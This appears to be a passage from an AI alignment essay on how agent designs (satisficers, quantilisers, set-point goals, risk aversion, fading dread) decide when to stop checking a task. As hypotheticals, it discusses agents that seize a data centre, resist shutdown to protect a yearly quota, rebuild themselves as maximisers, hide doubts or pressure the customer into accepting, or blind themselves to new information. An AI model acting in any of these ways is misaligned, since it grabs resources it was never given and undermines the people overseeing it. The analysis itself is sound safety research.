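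Armstrong argues that even this agent is dangerous if it can change itself. A maximiser always makes the best available choice, so it would serve the objective at least as well as a satisficer would. Becoming a maximiser is therefore one way to reach the target, and may well be easier than working out a complicated plan. A paperclip agent that was 90 per cent sure of its batch could reach 99 per cent by counting twice or by building a maximiser to look after the clips, and its rule gives it no reason to prefer counting.

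Another reader described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally the satisficer is on a game show and wants to average 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so she would average 8.5 and miss her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and average exactly 9, so she rewrites herself. Someone pointed out in reply that Sally could plan her whole strategy in advance instead, but then she would already be behaving like a maximiser.

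The objection is strongest when the required level of confidence is hard to reach. After two quick counts, the paperclip agent is more than 99 per cent sure and needs to do nothing more. If it had to be 99.9999999 per cent sure and suspected it had a blind spot, building a maximiser might look like the easiest option. A program that can't edit itself or start other programs doesn't have this option, but few useful agents are so limited.

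### Deadlines and yearly quotas

Depending on how it is worded, a time limit may stop an agent from checking regardless of how confident the agent is. Gallow's milk-fetching AI, which had to deliver the milk as soon as possible, would still have a reason to check the fridge afterwards, because delivering the milk late is better than not delivering it at all.

One solution on the puzzle's page was to tell the agent to make 32 paperclips and halt as quickly as possible. The agent then has to hurry its checking as well as its delivery. If each minute before halting costs it a penny and a count takes two minutes, it makes two counts, as it would if each count cost 2 pence. The instruction amounts to a price on time and has the same weakness. An agent might halt and leave another program counting, so the designer would have to define halting so that the agent's helpers must stop too.

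After a fixed deadline, by contrast, the agent has no reason to keep checking. Suppose the objective is to have 32 good clips at noon and the agent finishes them at 11:50. If checking carries no penalty, the agent will check for all ten minutes, and it may look for ways to count faster. After noon, it can no longer change whether there were 32 good clips at noon.

Even a noon deadline doesn't quite stop a pure maximiser if its checks are free. There might be a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast and noon hasn't come yet, which would make another count slightly better than none. But after two clean counts of a £10 batch, that chance makes another count worth only about a millionth of a penny, so almost any price per count would end the checking. A deadline combined with a small price is much more effective than a deadline alone.

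Dread can continue after the noon deadline because the agent may still doubt whether it succeeded. If it gets a reward for relief, it gains from counting the clips at one o'clock, although it can no longer fix anything that matters. The designer would have to make the dread signal end at noon too.

A yearly quota gives the agent something to lose by checking too much. Suppose it must make a new batch in each of the next 20 years, and seizing a data centre to verify this year's clips has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making people shut the agent down for good. That risk means an average loss of 0.02 batches. After two counts that found nothing wrong, using the data centre could save at most 0.0011 of a batch, so the agent doesn't seize it.

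The quota is less reassuring if the agent may have misread a standing order. The same misreading would spoil the batch every year, so the remaining 2.2 per cent risk now means an expected loss of about 0.43 of a batch, over 20 times the expected loss from being shut down. The agent would presumably phone the customer first. But if it couldn't reach her, the quota would give it more reason to do something drastic.

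An agent with a yearly quota would also have more reason to protect itself. A 5 per cent chance of being switched off before making any more batches reduces its expected output by a twentieth of a batch when one remains to be made, and by a whole batch when 20 remain. A yearly quota may therefore reduce recounting and increase resistance to shutdown.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

An agent might also avoid extremes if it didn't always choose the best action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent, called a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions, such as those people would take in its place and how often they would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best ones, perhaps the top 10 per cent.

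If s is the share it picks from and γ is the ordinary probability of an action, then, leaving aside ties at the boundary,

probability of choosing an action = γ / s if it is in the top share, and 0 otherwise

Taking the top tenth makes each action in that group ten times as likely as before, and no action can become more than ten times as likely. This gives Taylor's bound on harm:

average cost of the quantiliser's choice ≤ (1 / s) × average cost of an ordinary choice

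The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. If people very rarely do a harmful thing, a quantiliser does it rarely too.

Suppose the designer knows how workers usually check a batch of paperclips, and the quantiliser picks from the top tenth of their plans by probability of success:

| Plan | Share of workers | Chance that the quantiliser chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One count | 60% | 0 |
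| Two counts | 30% | 0 |
| Three counts | 9% | 90% |
| Four counts | Just under 1% | Just under 10% |
| Seize a data centre to run more tests | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

A maximiser with free checks would seize the data centre, whereas the quantiliser usually makes three counts, which wastes about a penny. Whatever utility the agent uses to rank the plans, even one reflecting extreme dread, the quantiliser can't make seizing the data centre more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution.

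Quantilisers also offer an answer to Armstrong. Building a maximiser may help an agent reach a target, but it doesn't necessarily help it pick at random from ordinary actions. MIRI says a quantiliser that classes such delegation as bizarre will avoid it. This is reassuring only while people rarely delegate this way. In a workshop where everyone hands inspections to a powerful program, starting one would be an ordinary action.

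MIRI's summary warns that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and the paperclip example shows why. Suppose the agent decides after each count whether to count again. Of the workers who have counted once, 40 per cent count a second time, a quarter of those count a third time, and a tenth of those count a fourth. Counting again always ranks higher than stopping, so each time it fills the top tenth from which the agent chooses, and the agent is certain to reach four counts. If at least a tenth of workers went on after every count, the agent would never stop, although hardly any worker would count a hundred times.

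The bound on harm weakens in the same way. One choice can make a harmful action ten times as likely, but five separate choices can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely. The agent should therefore choose a whole plan at once, which is difficult on a long, unpredictable task. Its designer also needs a sensible set of ordinary actions, because a set drawn from records of people who check compulsively would make endless checking ordinary.

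### Several goals with set points

Living things often need the right amount of something, such as warmth or food, and too much is as bad as too little. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI agents several goals of this kind. Each has a set point, and the agent tries to keep a total such as this one small:

loss = w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …

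Here x is the actual amount of something, t is its set point and w is its importance. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones, so the agent has a reason to attend to whichever need is furthest from its set point. Pihlakas expects an agent told to make 100 paperclips to stop at about that number and rest if its other needs are also met.

An agent told to make exactly thirty-two clips has no motive to make more, since a thirty-third would be as bad as a missing one. It still has a motive to keep counting them, because even a 0.11 per cent chance that a clip is missing adds to the expected loss, and another count would reduce that loss. The agent stops checking only if checking disturbs another goal, such as keeping the workshop's electricity use near its usual level.

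Pihlakas recognises that an AI with an extremely strong safety goal might use the universe's resources to verify that it was safe, so he wants safety checks to have diminishing returns too. But diminishing returns alone can't end the checking, because Bostrom's agent already has them and keeps checking. Even an agent with competing goals could leave a helper to guard the paperclips while it pursued its other goals.

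He also warns about goals that an agent can't satisfy. Such a goal always remains furthest from its target, so it takes all the agent's attention unless the agent can give it up. A dread signal with a set point of zero doubt would be a goal of this kind.

Experiments suggest that describing set points to a language model isn't enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a number near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model received the current value, the full history and its rewards, then chose how much to add. Adding earned a small reward, but drifting more than 10 units from the target brought a much larger penalty.

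Both models mostly succeeded when they had one number to control. When they had two independent numbers, they often began well and then pushed one far past its target. By the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 at a time to a number that was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the task's rules, that step brought a reward of 325 for adding and a penalty of about 110,000.

The researchers suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions instead of responding to the results. They also wonder whether the models had trouble waiting, which is the right response when a number is too high and only chance can bring it down. Both models could wait when they had one number to control, so they seemed to understand the idea.

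The researchers ran each model only ten times on each task, and both models date from 2024. They gave the models instructions but didn't train them on set-point rewards, so a trained agent might do much better. The models also always saw the exact numbers, so the experiment didn't test how they act under uncertainty. It still shows that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then go far beyond it.

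### Risk aversion over resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, would train agents to care less about each additional unit of resources. Its main purpose is to stop misaligned AIs from rebelling. It recommends the following utility function, where w is the agent's wealth and a is the strength of its risk aversion:

utility = 1 − e^(−aw)

Utility rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1, so immense wealth is worth little more than modest wealth. Suppose a is 0.01 per dollar and the agent would have a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it tried, and would get nothing if it failed. If it cooperates instead, there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, whereas an agent that valued every dollar equally would demand nearly the whole universe.

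Making an agent more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an agent that can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. The agent cooperates when its risk-aversion parameter, *a*, is 0.01, but a much more risk-averse agent would steal because the $10 is nearly certain.

Too much risk aversion can also increase checking. Suppose the paperclip agent earns £10 for a good batch and pays for its own counts. With its risk aversion coefficient, a, at 0.01 per pound, it makes the usual two counts. With a at 0.5, it makes four because it is strongly averse to ending up with nothing. That is as many as an agent that gives failure a hundred times the weight.

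Being averse to losing resources is different from dreading failure at a task. An agent that cares about its wealth counts the cost of a check as a loss, and the customer can compensate it for a bad batch. An agent that cares only about making 32 good clips will spend everything it has on checking them, and no payment can compensate it for failing.

Such an agent could nevertheless appear risk-averse over resources. Suppose counting is its only use for money. Each 2 pence buys a count that removes nine tenths of the remaining faults, so after spending w pence on a new batch its chance of success is about

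1 − 0.1 × e^(−1.15w)

Apart from the factor of 0.1, this has the form that Forethought recommends. If the agent had no other money, it would prefer a certain 2 pence to an even chance of owning the universe, because the 2 pence would raise its chance of success to 99 per cent and the gamble would raise it to at most 95. So people could buy its cooperation very cheaply, but it would spend every penny on counting again. If a training process tested only its choices between gambles, the agent might pass even though it never stops counting.

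*Risk-Averse AIs* also says that caring less about extra money needn't make an agent work less hard for it, and suggests training agents to work equally hard at any level of wealth. That makes them more useful employees, but it means that risk aversion doesn't determine when they stop.

### Changing the dread signal

If dread keeps the agent working, the designer could change the signal itself, for example by making reassurance worth less each time, like the halved bonus that ended checking in Prasad's agents. In the earlier example of a reward for relief, the agent gained 9.9 pence whenever a count lowered its doubt, and its doubt then returned. If the reward halves each time, the first four counts bring 9.9, 5.0, 2.5 and 1.2 pence. Each count costs 2 pence, so the agent stops after the third.

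The designer has to decide when the reward should return to its full value. If it never returns, relief won't prompt another count even after someone drops the tray. If it returns with every new kind of check, an inventive agent can keep finding new kinds. New evidence of a possible fault is probably the best reason to restore it. The designer also needs to reduce the reward for relief rather than the relief itself. An agent that stayed just as worried after every count might check for longer, as the compulsive hand washers did when washing calmed them slowly.

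Designers could also let the agent's dread of failure fade. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggested a "boredom function", which would make an AI tire of rechecking once it was sure enough and move on to something else. Suppose the agent gives failure a hundred times its proper weight, and this weight halves after every clean count. The agent then makes three counts instead of four, a saving of only one.

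Fading helps much more with precautions against a danger that returns every day. The agent with the hundredfold weight valued a day's protection from rust at £1, so it hired a dehumidifier at 50 pence a day for 100 days. If the weight halves after each uneventful day, the agent values protection at 50 pence on the second day and 25 pence on the third. It then hires the dehumidifier for at most two days and spends at most £1 instead of £50.

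The weight the agent puts on failure should stop falling when it reaches the customer's own, or the agent will eventually ignore real dangers. If the agent can foresee that its dread of failure will fade, it might also regard becoming less careful as a threat to the clips and set up a permanent guard while the dread lasts.

The agent could also ask a person to resolve its doubt. Another commenter thought that after a few photographs of the clips, a machine's main uncertainty would be whether they were what the user meant, so any reasonably capable machine would ask. Someone replied that a maximiser would ask and then continue with all its other checks. Both are right, because asking is often the most valuable check but ends the work only if the user's acceptance counts as completion.

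In a good handover, the agent would tell the customer that it counted the clips twice and found no fault, but never confirmed their size. She could then decide whether to measure one. If the agent still felt dread after she accepted the batch, it might keep asking whether she was sure, like a person with OCD who keeps asking a partner whether the stove is off. Making acceptance the goal also gives the agent a reason to hide its doubts or press her to agree. She should therefore see the record of the checks, and the agent should gain nothing from her agreeing quickly.

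### Stopping too soon

Any of these rules can make an agent check too little. If the agent ships a new £10 batch without counting it, it saves about 4 pence in checks and loses an average of 99 pence through faults it would have found and repaired. A needless third count wastes about a penny, and each later one wastes up to 2 pence. The agent would have to make nearly 50 needless counts to waste as much as it loses by not counting at all.

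When checks use few resources, a rule that stops the agent slightly too late is safer than one that stops it slightly too early. This doesn't hold for drastic checks, because the harm to the customer from stopping too soon is at most the harm a bad batch would do, while the harm from over-insurance has no such limit if the agent can use other people's resources. A designer might sensibly allow a few extra counts but forbid the agent to buy a second computer.

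Some rules cause agents to stop checking early by giving them a reason to avoid information that could lower their confidence. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered a satisficer that must never let its expected success fall below the target. Once it reached the target, this agent would blind itself or switch itself off, since its estimate could never fall without new information. Under such a rule, the paperclip agent might cover its camera after two clean counts and leave the remaining faults uncorrected.

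An agent with a blind spot it doesn't know about also stops too soon, and lowering its dread or increasing the penalty for each count would not fix this. Requiring different kinds of checks would help. If the agent must phone the customer after two counts, and the call catches nine in ten misreadings, the risk falls from 2.3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.
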